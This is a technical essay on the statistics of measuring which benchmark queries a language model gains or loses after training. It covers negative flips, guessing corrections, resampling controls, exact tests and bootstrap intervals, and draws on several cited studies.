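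Two copies of the same image classifier, trained from different random starting points, both reached 78.3% accuracy but differed on 10.4% of the images. This implies a negative flip rate of about 5.2% with no improvement in accuracy. Replacing AlexNet with a far more accurate classifier still produced negative flips on 3% of the images.

The paper divides the number of flips by the total number of cases, but also gives a relative rate, which compares the observed flips with the number expected if the two models' errors were independent. For one pair of models with error rates of about 30% each, independent errors would have produced negative flips on 21% of the images, but the actual figure was 6.4%. Adding a training penalty for departing from the old model, weighted towards images the old model got right, cut this to 2.4% with almost the same accuracy.

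Researchers have since used negative flips to study language model updates and preference training. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) applies them to models that learn to decline unanswerable questions. It counts the correct answers that a model loses when it starts declining, and separately examines those it had gained in the previous training stage.

In *RAGFlip*, Irankhah and Arif (2026) applied the same table to retrievers, which find passages for a question-answering system. They replaced BM25, an older method based on matching words, with neural retrievers. A question counted as supported if at least one relevant passage appeared among the top results. On one collection of 3,452 questions, using the top ten results, BM25 supported 1,600 questions and a neural retriever called E5 supported 2,959. E5 fixed 1,422 of the questions BM25 had failed (76.8%)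 and broke 63 of those BM25 had supported (3.9%).

Under this definition, three neural retrievers failed on 1.9% to 2.4% of the queries that BM25 solved on another collection. When Irankhah and Arif required every relevant passage to appear in the top ten, the range was 12.3% to 17.3%. The ranked lists were the same in both cases, so the difference came entirely from the definition of success.

Continual learning research studies models that learn a sequence of tasks. The main problem it addresses is catastrophic forgetting, where learning a new task worsens performance on earlier ones. In 2017, Lopez-Paz and Ranzato defined backward transfer as the effect of learning a new task on performance on earlier ones, which can be positive or negative. Backward transfer is measured for whole tasks, but in 2019 Toneva and colleagues tracked forgetting for single training examples. They found that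 some examples are never forgotten once learned, while others are forgotten easily.

### Forgetting across post-training

Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues applied the case-by-case count to post-training in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025). They call the share of lost questions forgetting and the share of newly solved ones backward transfer. They avoid averages because, they argue, knowing one US president does not make up for forgetting another. This argument is strong for facts but weaker for a maths benchmark, where the queries are examples of a broader skill and losing one while gaining a similar one may leave that skill unchanged.

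The study tests almost 30 pairings of a model with a type of training, on 12 public benchmarks with close to 100 subdomains. Most of the questions are multiple choice. The researchers had the models write out their reasoning before answering, and sampled at temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.95. They gave base models a few worked examples to show the answer format.

A model can get a multiple-choice question right by guessing and then guess wrong after training, so Harmon and colleagues subtract an estimate of such flips. They assume that on a question with k options the model either knows the answer or guesses evenly among the options. For every k − 1 wrong guesses there should then be one lucky one. With accuracy a, lucky guesses make up

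x = (1 − a) / (k − 1)

of all questions. A loss by chance needs a lucky guess before training and a wrong answer after it, so the correction is

chance forgetting = x_before × (1 − a_after)

adjusted forgetting = max(raw forgetting − chance forgetting, 0)

For backward transfer, the chance term is (1 − a_before) × x_after. Both chance terms expand to (1 − a_before)(1 − a_after)/(k − 1), so the correction subtracts the same amount from losses and gains. The net change stays the same unless losses or gains reach zero.

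In the paper's example, accuracy on four-option questions falls from 80% to 70% and raw forgetting is 10%, which assumes that the model solved no new questions. Lucky guesses before training make up 0.20/3, or 6.7%, of the questions. Multiplying this by the error rate after training, 0.30, gives 2%, and subtracting that from raw forgetting gives an adjusted forgetting of 8%. The paper and its 2026 conference version both give about 6%, which does not follow from the formula.

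Harmon and colleagues also report ceilings for forgetting and backward transfer. Forgetting can't exceed the share of questions that the model knew rather than guessed before training, (k × a_before − 1)/(k − 1), which is 73.3% for 80% accuracy on four options. Dividing forgetting by this ceiling gives the lost rate among the questions that could be lost. The ceiling for backward transfer is the share known after training, which differs from the share that the base model had left to learn. For QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, adjusted backward transfer was 10.3% against a ceiling of 78.6%. Its base model knew 72.3% by the same estimate, which left 27.7% to learn, and the gain is over a third of that.

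The table gives adjusted totals for six of the models, as percentages of all questions:

| Model | Kind of training | Lost | Newly solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B Instruct | Instruction tuning | 8.9 | 8.6 |
| QwQ-32B | Reasoning, from a base model | 5.4 | 10.3 |
| R1 Distill Llama 8B | Reasoning, from a base model | 9.3 | 15.4 |
| s1.1 32B | Reasoning, small dataset | 3.9 | 6.2 |
| OpenMath2 8B | Maths, large dataset | 28.8 | 4.2 |
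| INTELLECT-2 32B | Further reinforcement learning | 1.3 | 1.4 |

The Coder model newly solved or lost more than a sixth of the questions, but the gains and losses almost cancelled out. Instruction tuning and reasoning training from a base model mostly caused low to moderate forgetting, and the gains were largest in maths and logic. QwQ-32B newly solved 22.5% of the maths questions and lost 1.5%. In the culture category, which covers sport and films, it newly solved 2.9% and lost 15.7%.

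Further reasoning training on small datasets produced few gains or losses. On large datasets the results varied widely, and no single factor explained them, although broader training data seemed to help. Models trained mainly on code or maths tended to lose more. Averaging a model's weights from before and after training, which some earlier work had recommended for reducing forgetting, did not reliably help.

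### What the guessing correction leaves out

Even for pure guessing, the formula can subtract too little. Suppose a model has 80% accuracy on four-option questions and training changes nothing. Under the paper's assumptions, it always answers 73.3% of the questions correctly and guesses on the other 26.7%. It would guess right the first time and wrong the second on 26.7% × 1/4 × 3/4, or 5%, of the questions. The formula gives only 6.7% × 0.20, or 1.3%, because it applies the overall 20% error rate to the lucky guesses (6.7% of the questions), when three in four of them would turn wrong. About 3.7% of the questions would still count as forgotten.

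INTELLECT-2, which Harmon and colleagues think barely changed in training, has adjusted rates well below that. One likely reason is that models often repeat the same wrong answer instead of making a new guess each time.

The correction also does not account for random variation between samples drawn at temperature 0.6. If a question's success probability is 0.6 both before and after training, and each model answers it once, the question will look lost 24% of the time. This variation does not depend on the number of answer options, so it remains for free-form answers, where the guessing correction is close to zero because a lucky guess is very unlikely.

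In the conference version, Harmon and colleagues ran every benchmark with at least three random seeds. Averaging over seeds makes the rates more precise but doesn't remove chance flips, because each run has the same expected number of them. They also checked a stricter count, which uses only questions where two runs agree before training and two runs agree after it. Forgetting by this count correlated strongly with adjusted forgetting across subdomains. This correlation supports the comparisons between kinds of training more than the absolute rates, because a question whose success probability stays at 0.5 is still counted as lost one time in sixteen.

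Even a real change in the success rate may not be a change in knowledge. Harmon and colleagues note that forgetting may mean the model still has the information but no longer produces it when prompted, and that backward transfer often comes from eliciting knowledge the model already had. Code-trained models seemed to have forgotten a great deal when they gave them a plain chat prompt, partly because the models buried their answers in code. Much of the apparent forgetting disappeared when the prompt included worked examples.

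## How many queries appear to change when the model has not

Suppose an evaluator runs a benchmark of 1,000 queries twice on the same model, with no training in between. The model answers each query once per run, and its success probability p is 0.8 on every query. The probability that it answers a query incorrectly and then correctly is (1 − p) × p = 0.16, and the probability of the reverse is the same. The evaluator will see what look like about 160 newly solved queries and about 160 that the model no longer solves.

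These counts nearly cancel, so the score stays close to 80%. The newly solved rate is much more misleading. The model failed about 200 queries the first time and solved 160 of them the second time, which is a rate of 80% without any training.

When p differs between queries, the expected share of false changes in each direction is the average of p(1 − p), which depends on how the success probabilities are spread. A model that always solves 800 of the queries and never solves the other 200 also scores 80%, but none of its queries would appear to change. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) calls the average of p(1 − p) the prediction variance and separates it from the data variance, which arises because queries differ in difficulty. When Wang compared pairs of different models on MATH-500, the standard error from sampling answers was typically more than twice the standard error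 from the choice of queries, so most of the variation in per-query differences in a one-sample comparison came from sampling answers.

Greedy decoding has the same problem, because its answers are not fully repeatable. In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) ran the open model Qwen3-8B twice on 200 MATH-500 queries at temperature 0. Six queries appeared newly solved and nine appeared lost. In a separate test, they cut the number of changed verdicts from 16 to 4 by sending the requests one at a time instead of 64 at once. They also drew 128 random samples per query on each occasion. One of the "lost" queries had a success rate of 89.8% both times, and the success rate of one "newly solved" query fell from 13.3% to 2.3%.

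### At least one correct sample in K

Now suppose that a query counts as solved if at least one of K samples is correct. An unchanged query looks newly solved if the first K samples are all wrong and the next K include a correct one. The probability of this is

(1 − p)ᴷ × [1 − (1 − p)ᴷ]

and the probability of a false loss is the same. The expression has the form s(1 − s), which is never more than 25% and reaches that value when s = (1 − p)ᴷ is one half. This happens at p ≈ 0.69/K, or about 0.0027 for K = 256.

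The table gives the chance of a false change in each direction:

| p | K = 1 | K = 16 | K = 256 | K = 2,048 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 9% | 15% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.04 | 4% | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.01 | 1% | 13% | 7% | 0% |
| 0.0027 | 0.3% | 4% | 25% | 0.4% |
| 0.0005 | 0.05% | 0.8% | 11% | 23% |
| 0.0001 | 0.01% | 0.2% | 2% | 15% |

Drawing more samples moves the noisy zone towards rarer successes, but the peak chance of a false change stays at 25%. At K = 256, the chance is above 10% for any p between about 0.0005 and 0.0085. The number of false changes therefore depends on how many queries fall in that range. An easy benchmark may have hardly any such queries, while one chosen to be at the edge of the model's ability may have many.

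Xu and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B on 60 queries from AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. The model failed to solve 25 of them in 128 samples per query. In another 128 samples per query, without any training in between, it solved seven of those 25. A researcher who had trained the model between the two batches could have reported that it had learned to solve 28% of the queries it previously could not.

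### An exact test for one query

All seven of those queries had exactly one correct sample in the second batch. A change from 0 to 20 correct samples would be much harder to attribute to chance. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a form of Fisher's exact test to calculate how likely chance alone would be to produce such a change.

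Suppose a query has no correct answers in K samples before training and c correct answers in K samples afterwards. If the success probability did not change, all 2K samples come from the same distribution. Any particular arrangement of c correct and 2K − c incorrect samples then has probability pᶜ(1 − p)²ᴷ⁻ᶜ, wherever the correct ones fall. There are C(2K, c) ways to place the c correct samples, all equally likely, and C(K, c) of them put every correct sample in the second batch. The chance of this, given c correct samples in total, is

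C(K, c) / C(2K, c)

The unknown p has cancelled out, so the evaluator doesn't need to estimate it. The result is slightly below ½ᶜ, because each correct sample has roughly an even chance of falling in either batch. For K = 256:

| Correct samples after training (c) | Chance if p did not change |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 0.031 |
| 7 | 0.0075 |
| 10 | 0.0009 |
| 13 | 0.0001 |

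A single success is not evidence of improvement, because it was equally likely to appear in either batch. The same numbers apply to a query that had c correct samples before training and none afterwards.

The probability in the table is a p-value, which is unrelated to the success probability p. It is the chance of a split at least this lopsided if nothing changed. It is not the chance that nothing changed, which also depends on how often training really improves performance on queries of this kind.

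### Testing hundreds of queries

Yuan and colleagues applied the test to Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three benchmarks it was not trained on. The base model solved 711 of the 976 queries at least once in 256 samples and failed the other 265 every time. After two passes through the training data (epoch 2), 70 of those 265 had at least one correct sample. Of these 70, 27 had two or more and 3 had five or more.

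By epoch 20, 38 of the 265 queries counted as solved, including 17 with two or more correct samples and 3 with five or more. The model no longer solved 152 of the 711 queries it could previously solve. The base model had solved 91 of those 152 at least twice and 32 at least five times.

Five correct samples give a p-value of 0.031, which is below the usual limit of 0.05. But that limit allows up to one false alarm in 20 tests on average, so false alarms can add up when an evaluator tests 265 queries. The Bonferroni correction divides the limit by the number of tests, lowering it to 0.05/265, or about 0.0002. To pass, a query would need at least 13 correct samples out of 256. A less strict method, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, limits the expected share of false alarms among the queries it flags. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that is no more than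 0.05 × r/265, where r is its rank. It then flags the query with that p-value and all those ranked before it.

At epoch 20, only one of the newly solved queries had ten or more correct samples, so at most one can pass either correction. It would need at least 13 correct samples to pass. At epoch 2, at most three queries can pass. Yuan and colleagues do not apply such a correction, and their published counts are not detailed enough to tell whether any query passes.

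They also report that, over six checkpoints, 134 of the 265 queries were solved at least once, and 68 were solved at two or more checkpoints in a row. They argue that repeated successes are harder to attribute to a single lucky sample. This is true, but a small, unchanged success probability can also produce repeated successes. If p stays at 0.0027, each checkpoint has a 50% chance of producing a correct answer, so the query has a 98% chance of being solved at least once in six checkpoints and a 67% chance of being solved at two or more in a row.

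The evidence for losses is much stronger. At epoch 20, 32 queries had gone from five or more correct samples to none, and 3 had gone the other way. If the model had not changed, the two moves would be equally likely, and 32 or more losses out of 35 would occur by chance about twice in ten million. This comparison pools all the queries, so it can show that some losses were real but not which ones.

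Failing a strict test doesn't show that a query stayed the same, either. If training raises p from 0 to 0.02, the model will produce about five correct answers in 256 samples, too few to pass the Bonferroni limit. More base samples make such gains easier to detect. With B samples before training and K after, the formula becomes C(K, c)/C(B + K, c). Xu and colleagues combined 11 batches of 128 samples from their base model, giving B = 1,408. Against this baseline, two correct samples out of 128 after training have a p-value of 0.007. With only one base batch, reaching that level takes seven correct samples. They calculate that, for a query the base model never solved, the larger baseline raises the chance of detecting a true q of 0.02 from 1% to 73%.

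### Choosing queries by their base result

Regression to the mean also produces false gains. When an evaluator selects queries because the model did badly on them, some are selected because of bad luck that usually won't repeat. The model's score on these queries will therefore tend to be higher the next time, even if the model hasn't changed.

For example, suppose a model has a 0.1 probability of solving each query in half of a benchmark and a 0.5 probability for each query in the other half. An evaluator draws eight samples per query and selects the queries with at most one correct answer. The average success rate on the selected queries is 6.1% in the first batch, but it will be about 11.7% in a second batch from the same model. The remaining queries will appear to get worse, falling from 47.6% to 43.5%. An evaluator who looked only at the selected queries would conclude that the model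 had nearly doubled its success rate.

*Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) found this kind of pattern when comparing two versions of Llama on 2,000 multiple-choice questions, with ten samples per question. After excluding questions that were always right or always wrong in both versions, 454 had a success rate of 0.2 or less in the old version. By the paper's criterion, 163 of these reliably improved and none got worse. Of the 187 questions with a rate of at least 0.8, 105 got worse and none improved. Cacioli attributes part of this to regression to the mean, but argues that it can't explain everything because the losses were concentrated in physics. For a pair of Qwen models, the losses were concentrated in law.

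The criterion for a reliable change probably adds to the problem. It uses one margin of error for all questions, including the many on which the model never varies, so a difference of two correct answers in ten counts as reliable. A question with p = 0.5 in both versions would show a difference at least that large about half the time. By the same criterion, a quarter of the changes under greedy decoding were unreliable, and a stricter criterion would have rejected more.

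The usual remedy is to select queries with one batch of samples and measure the baseline with another. Xu and colleagues did this when they built a set of 1,163 queries that Qwen3-8B solved about half of the time. They chose the queries using eight samples each, discarded those samples, and drew 128 new ones as the baseline. Many queries were further from a 50% success rate in the new samples than in the first batch. The set therefore had fewer queries near 50% than intended, but this could not create false gains or losses.

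Fresh samples do not solve the problem if the evaluator again selects queries by their results. Choosing the queries with no correct answer in the baseline batch does this, however many samples the batch contains. The model will solve some of them in the next batch, as it did with seven of the 25 AIME queries.

### The resampling control

An evaluator can measure all of these effects by drawing a second, independent batch of samples from the unchanged base model. This resampling control must use the same prompts, decoding settings, grader, number of samples and definition of solved as the evaluation after training. Any query whose solved status differs between the two base batches is a false change. If 40 queries are newly solved after training and 35 are newly solved in the control, there is little evidence that training made any query solvable.

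Yuan and colleagues report no second batch from their base model, so the number of gains to expect by chance on their 265 queries is unknown. Xu and colleagues did measure it for AIME. They had 11 base batches, which can be paired as "before" and "after" in 110 ways. Among queries with no correct answer in the "before" batch, 17.6% had at least one in the "after" batch, 5.8% had at least two, and 0.3% had at least five. The last column below applies these percentages to the 265 queries:

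| Correct samples | Epoch 2 | Epoch 20 | Expected with no change, at the AIME rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 70 | 38 | 47 |
| At least 2 | 27 | 17 | 15 |
| At least 5 | 3 | 3 | 1 |

This is only an illustration, because the model, the queries and the number of samples were different. It suggests that chance could explain a large part of the gains at epoch 2 and perhaps all of those at epoch 20. However, training lowered the model's chance of solving many borderline queries, which makes lucky successes rarer. Some of the 38 gains may therefore be real even if an unchanged model would have produced more than 38. Yuan and colleagues also have evidence from separate training experiments that does not depend on these counts.

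One control batch may not be enough. In the first pair of batches that Xu and colleagues compared, no query went from zero correct samples to two or more, but the average across all 110 pairs was 5.8%. The first pair alone therefore made a threshold of two look safer than it was. Estimates from only four base batches ranged from 2.2% to 9.8%, and it took nine batches to keep estimates within two percentage points of the final figure. The benchmark had only 60 queries, fewer than half of them unsolved, so a larger one should need fewer batches.

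The additional batches need not take much extra compute. A study that trains a model in several ways usually evaluates the base model at the start of each run, and each of these evaluations is another base batch. Xu and colleagues obtained their 11 batches this way.

They also tried to calculate the number of false gains instead of measuring it. The obvious method, using each query's observed success rate as its p, gave 4.4% for gains of two or more correct samples, compared with the measured 5.8%. This estimate is too low because a query that has never been solved gets p = 0, which rules out a lucky success later. A statistical model that gave such queries a small positive p came closer, at 4.9%.

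The control should also have as many evaluations as the training run. Xu and colleagues labeled each of the 1,163 queries by comparing its success rate with a threshold of about one half. A query near the threshold kept its previous label until a later evaluation put it clearly on the other side, so each additional evaluation was another chance for a false change. With two evaluations, the unchanged model appeared to gain 4 queries and lose 5. With four, it typically appeared to gain 10 and lose 8. One of the trained models gained 149 and lost 106, far more than the control, so most of those changes were real.

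Xu and colleagues checked their exact test by treating each base batch in turn as the result of training. The test flagged 13 of 660 cases at the 5% level, and none after a correction for multiple tests. The corrected test could still detect real gains. Among 22 AIME queries that the base model had solved at most five times in 1,408 samples, it flagged 8 to 11 after distillation from a stronger model, but no more than 2 after any kind of self-training. For the ten queries that the base model had never solved, the difference between distillation and self-training on majority-vote answers could have been due to chance.

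Researchers use similar controls for changes other than training. *Same Agent, Different Answers* (2026) measures how often a question-answering system's answers change when its documents change, then subtracts how often they differ between repeated runs under the same conditions. For one model, 7.25 percentage points remained after the subtraction, although accuracy rose only from 38% to 41%, which could be due to chance.

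As a different check, Cacioli's study shuffled the labels "old version" and "new version". Swapping all ten answers to a question between versions reverses the direction of that question's change but not its size. The shuffle can therefore show whether changes tend to be improvements, but it doesn't replace a resampling control because it can't show whether there are more changes than chance would produce.

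An evaluator can also check lost queries by drawing more samples from the trained model. *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (2026) compared two points in a reinforcement learning run, with 320 samples for each of 150 problems. The model solved 33 problems only at the earlier point and none only at the later one. An unchanged model would be as likely to gain a problem as to lose one, so a split of 33 to 0 rules out chance as the main explanation. With up to 2,048 more samples per problem, the later model still solved none of the 33 lost problems, but it solved all of a comparison group of 33 problems, which had been solved at both points, within 64 samples. This shows that the lost problems had become very hard for the model to solve and were not just missed by chance in the first batch.

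### When two training runs change the same queries

A researcher might instead look for queries that two separate training runs both newly solve, but this overlap does not by itself show that the gains are real. Fetanat (2026) withdrew an argument of this kind in *Can We Tell What GRPO Post-Training Added?* An earlier version of the analysis compared two runs that differed only in their random seed and used the overlap between the prompts that changed in each run as evidence that a small gain on coding tasks was more than sampling noise.

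Each prompt counted as solved if any of 32 samples was correct, so prompts that the model almost always or almost never solves would hardly ever change by chance. Chance changes are therefore concentrated on the borderline prompts, which are the same in both runs. The original calculation instead assumed that chance changes would be spread evenly over all the prompts.

Suppose that 40 of the 421 coding prompts are borderline, with an even chance of being solved in any batch, and that the rest never change. If training does nothing, each run will still appear to change about 20 prompts relative to the base model. Any two runs will have ten of these changed prompts in common on average, compared with about one if the changes were spread evenly over all 421 prompts.

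The overlap would be half of the changed prompts even with a different mix of success probabilities, because both runs are compared with the same base batch. When a prompt's result in the first run differs from its base result, its result in the second run must match one of the two. If the model never changed, it is equally likely to match either, so half of the prompts that look changed in the first run also look changed in the second.

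The shared changes went in the same direction in both runs, which Fetanat had also counted as evidence. But the runs had to agree, because a prompt is either solved or unsolved. If the base model failed a prompt and both runs changed the result, both must have solved it.

Fetanat no longer reports the number of overlapping prompts, because the program grading the code accepted some wrong answers. Both flaws in the argument would remain even with a perfect grader. A valid version would need three batches from the base model, with two standing in for the training runs. The researcher could then check whether the real runs overlap more than those two batches do.

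## Estimating gains and losses across a whole benchmark

A resampling control counts false changes between two batches of samples. Reporting how much a model gained and lost over a whole benchmark also requires an estimate of how uncertain those totals are. Chance affects these totals in three ways: the model could have given different answers to the same queries, the benchmark could have contained different queries, and the same training could have run with a different random seed, which changes things like the order of the training data and produces a slightly different model.

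Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the queries as a random draw from a much larger pool of possible queries. With n queries and K samples per query, the variance of a model's accuracy is

(variance of p across queries + mean of p(1 − p) / K) / n

*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) derives the same formula for agents. Raising K shrinks only the second term. More attempts can make the score on these queries as precise as the evaluator likes, but they add no information about other queries and can't correct an unrepresentative benchmark.

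In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine models 20 times each on three maths benchmarks, changing only the seed that controls the sampling of answers. They report standard deviations of 5 to 15 points between runs, with the largest on the small benchmarks. If answers to 30 queries are sampled independently, the standard deviation of the score can't exceed 9.1 points, so the 15 is probably the range between the highest and lowest scores. In their results table, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B averages 28.7% on the 30 queries of AIME 2024, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points.

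They recommend at least ten runs for benchmarks this small, which would bring the standard error of the average down to about 1.5 points. That figure includes only the error from sampling answers. By Miller's formula, the choice of 30 queries contributes an error of about 6.7 points, which repeated runs don't reduce.

The choice of queries matters less in a before-and-after comparison, because a hard query tends to be hard for both models. The evaluator should therefore subtract the two results query by query before calculating the standard error. Wang's example is HumanEval, which has 164 programming queries. For two models near 50% accuracy, a difference must be about 11 points to be significant if the evaluator ignores the pairing and draws one sample per query. With pairing and many samples per query, 2 to 4 points are enough.

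### Training seeds

Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned a model three times on the same Greek reasoning data, changing only the training seed. The scores were 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. They had estimated the uncertainty from the choice of queries at ±3.4 points, so the difference between runs was larger than the error bar they would normally have reported. They calculate that reliably detecting a 6.3-point difference between two training recipes would take about 11 runs of each, and detecting a 3.2-point difference would take about 40. These run counts are rough because they rely on a spread estimated from only three runs.

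Some of the variation between runs comes from sources other than training. *When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO under three seeds and got pass@256 scores of 43.3%, 47.8% and 44.4% on AIME, or 39, 43 and 40 of 90 queries. A few borderline queries could produce that spread even if the three models were equally good.

| Error bar | Samples drawn | Choice of queries | Training seed |
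|---|---|---|---|
| Spread between repeated evaluations of one model | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Standard error or bootstrap across queries | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Spread between training runs on the same queries | Covered | Not covered | Covered |

The second kind also covers sampling noise, because each query's observed success rate already contains it. *Visual Evidence Prototype-Guided Policy Optimization for Visual Reasoning* (2026) provides an example of the third kind, comparing two reinforcement learning methods under three seeds. The new method was ahead by 3.24, 3.70 and 2.50 points, and a t-test on these differences gives a 95% interval of 1.64 to 4.65 points. The interval applies only to the paper's 14 benchmarks.

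A claim that one particular model improved doesn't need several training runs, but a claim that a training method improves models does.

### Noise adds to both the gain and the loss

The graded gain averages the increases in success probability over all queries, and the graded loss averages the decreases. An evaluator has only the observed success rates, so the naive estimate uses them in place of the true probabilities p and q.

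Suppose that a query has p = q = 0.5 and the evaluator draws 16 samples before training and 16 after. The two observed rates will usually differ a little, and the naive estimate counts any increase as a gain and any decrease as a loss. Neither can be negative, so the errors don't cancel out across queries. On a benchmark of such queries, the naive estimate would show an average gain of 7.0 points and an average loss of 7.0 points, even though the model hadn't changed. With 64 samples, both would still be 3.5 points.

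For any query, let D be the observed change, whose average over repeated experiments is q − p. The naive gain is max(D, 0) and the naive loss is max(−D, 0). Sampling noise can only raise the average of each, because each function keeps changes in one direction and replaces changes in the other with zero. But the gain minus the loss always equals D, so noise raises both averages by the same amount, and their difference is an unbiased estimate of the change in pass@1.

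Subtracting the gain found in a resampling control would overcorrect for this noise. The noise adds most when a query hasn't changed, as is assumed for every query in the control. It adds almost nothing when a query has changed a lot, because the observed direction of change is then nearly always right.

### Splitting the samples

The naive estimate is too high because it uses the same samples to determine whether a query improved and by how much. The remedy is to use half of the samples to determine the direction of the change and the other half to measure its size.

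We split each query's samples into halves A and B, both before and after training, and call the observed changes in the two halves D_A and D_B. If D_A is positive, we add D_B to the gain. If D_A is negative, we add −D_B to the loss. If D_A is zero, we add half of D_B to the gain and half of −D_B to the loss. We then swap the halves, repeat the calculation, and average the two results.

Let w be the probability that half A points upwards, counting a tie as half. The two halves are independent, so the query's expected contribution to the gain is

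w × (q − p)

If the model improved on the query, the average contribution is at most q − p, because w is at most 1. If the model got worse, the true gain is zero and the average contribution is zero or negative. If it didn't change, the contribution averages zero. The split estimate of the gain is therefore never too high on average, and the same argument applies to the loss. The naive estimate is never too low on average, so the true value lies between the expected values of the two estimates.

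Negative contributions have to stay in the sum, because dropping them would bring the upward bias back. Suppose that in half A, a query has 3 correct samples out of 8 before training and 5 after, while in half B it has 4 before and 3 after. Half A shows an increase, so D_B = −1/8 goes into the gain. After the swap, half B shows a decrease, so −D_A = −2/8 goes into the loss. Averaging gives a gain of −1/16 and a loss of −2/16. The difference is +1/16, which is the query's overall change from 7 to 8 correct samples in 16. If the total for the whole benchmark is negative, the evaluator can report zero as the lower end.

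The gap between the two estimates shows how much the result depends on queries whose direction is unclear, and it shrinks as K grows. The bracket isn't a confidence interval, because both estimates vary from one experiment to the next, and in a small experiment both can be too high or both too low.

Using separate samples to select queries and to measure performance can change the result considerably. In *Beyond Repeated Sampling*, Labiad, Kowalski and colleagues (2026) selected 1,000 maths queries that a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model had failed in 128 attempts at each. Those attempts alone would give a pass@128 of zero, but sampling the same queries again gave 19.0%.

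### The paired bootstrap

A bootstrap can give a confidence interval for almost any of these totals. The evaluator draws n queries at random from the benchmark with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all, and keeps each query's results from before and after training paired. The evaluator then recalculates the total from the drawn queries. After repeating the draw and the calculation several thousand times, the evaluator uses the range of the middle 95% of the totals as the interval.

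The method assumes that the queries are independent draws from the population of interest. If they come in groups, such as several questions about one passage, the evaluator should draw whole groups. When Miller accounted for the groups in DROP, a reading benchmark, the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34.

A bootstrap also doesn't remove bias. If noise has inflated the naive gain by three points, the interval will be centred at least about three points too high. The interval includes variation between training seeds only if the evaluator accounts for it separately. Rath and colleagues resampled their 100 hard maths queries but kept all three training runs in every draw, so those intervals describe only the three models they trained. For their GSM8K scores, they used a random-effects calculation that adds the variation between runs.

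### McNemar's test

McNemar's exact test compares the number of newly solved queries with the number of lost ones and ignores queries that didn't change groups. If training had no effect, each remaining query would be equally likely to have moved in either direction.

If gains and losses are equally likely, the chance of a split at least as uneven as 5 gained and 1 lost, in either direction, is 2 × (1 + 6)/64, or 0.22. With six changed tasks, p falls below 0.05 only if all six change in the same direction. The common approximation, which divides the difference between the two counts by the square root of their sum, gives p = 0.10 here. Wang proves that this approximation, the bootstrap and the sign test (which is the same as McNemar's test here) agree when the counts are large. They can differ considerably on small benchmarks. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova,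 2025) found that intervals based on the normal approximation are usually far too narrow for benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred queries.

The test assumes that queries are independent and that the evaluator used the same number of samples before and after training. It remains valid when many changes are due to chance, since chance is equally likely to move a query in either direction. But it tests only for a net change, so if training really made 40 queries solvable and 40 others unsolvable, p would be 1.

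### Modelling the spread of success probabilities

Observed success rates are more spread out than the true probabilities, because sampling noise adds to the differences between queries. Evaluators can estimate the true spread with a hierarchical model. In the beta-binomial version, each query's success probability comes from a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. Each sample for that query is then correct with that probability, independently of the other samples. The evaluator chooses the α and β that make the observed counts of correct samples across all queries most likely.

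The fitted curve also improves the estimates for single queries. The success rate of a query with c correct samples out of K is estimated at (c + α)/(K + α + β), which pulls extreme rates towards the benchmark's average. With α = β = 0.5, a query with no correct answer in 16 samples gets an estimate of 2.9%. That figure depends on the assumed curve as well as the data. A beta distribution never gives a query exactly zero probability of success, so fitting one doesn't show whether the model can solve the query.

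Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, cite earlier work which found the plain beta too rigid and added a third parameter. Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026), in *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, combine up to four beta curves. From five samples per query on 3,600 science questions, they predicted results for 60 samples, such as the chance that all 60 are correct. Their average error was 1.4 points, compared with 13.7 for calculations from the raw success rates. On maths sets of 30 to 53 queries, the error fell less, from 14.8 to 6.6 points. They recommend direct estimates once the evaluator has as many samples as the prediction covers. For 30 AIME queries with five samples each, their intervals were 25 to 30 points wide.

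Estimating the gain and the loss requires a model of p and q together, because separate fits before and after training show how many queries are easy or hard each time but not which ones changed. A simpler option is to calculate the variance of the observed changes and subtract the part due to sampling, which gives the variance of the true changes without assuming a curve. This correction is important when K is small. With five samples per query on MATH-500, Wang's estimate of the variance was off by about 70% without the correction, even with 2,000 resampled queries.

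### More queries or more samples per query

For a paired comparison with K samples before and after, Miller gives the variance of the change in accuracy as

(variance of q − p + mean of p(1 − p) / K + mean of q(1 − q) / K) / n

In Miller's example with 198 queries, the smallest difference that the evaluator would detect 80% of the time falls from 13.2 to 7.5 points when K rises from 1 to 10. The example assumes that success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with a correlation of 0.5 between the models. Miller uses 1/9 for the variance of q − p, but these assumptions give 1/12, so the figures should be 12.9 and 6.8. Even with unlimited samples per query, the smallest detectable difference would be 5.7 points, and only more queries could lower it.

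For estimating how much accuracy changed on queries of this kind, new queries are always more useful than repeated samples. With 1,600 samples per model and the same assumptions, the standard error is 1.6 points for 1,600 queries sampled once and 3.2 points for 100 queries sampled 16 times. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found a similar difference on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark. Asking every question three times gave 1.6 to 2.4 times the error of a design that used the same budget for more questions and then for more prompt wordings.

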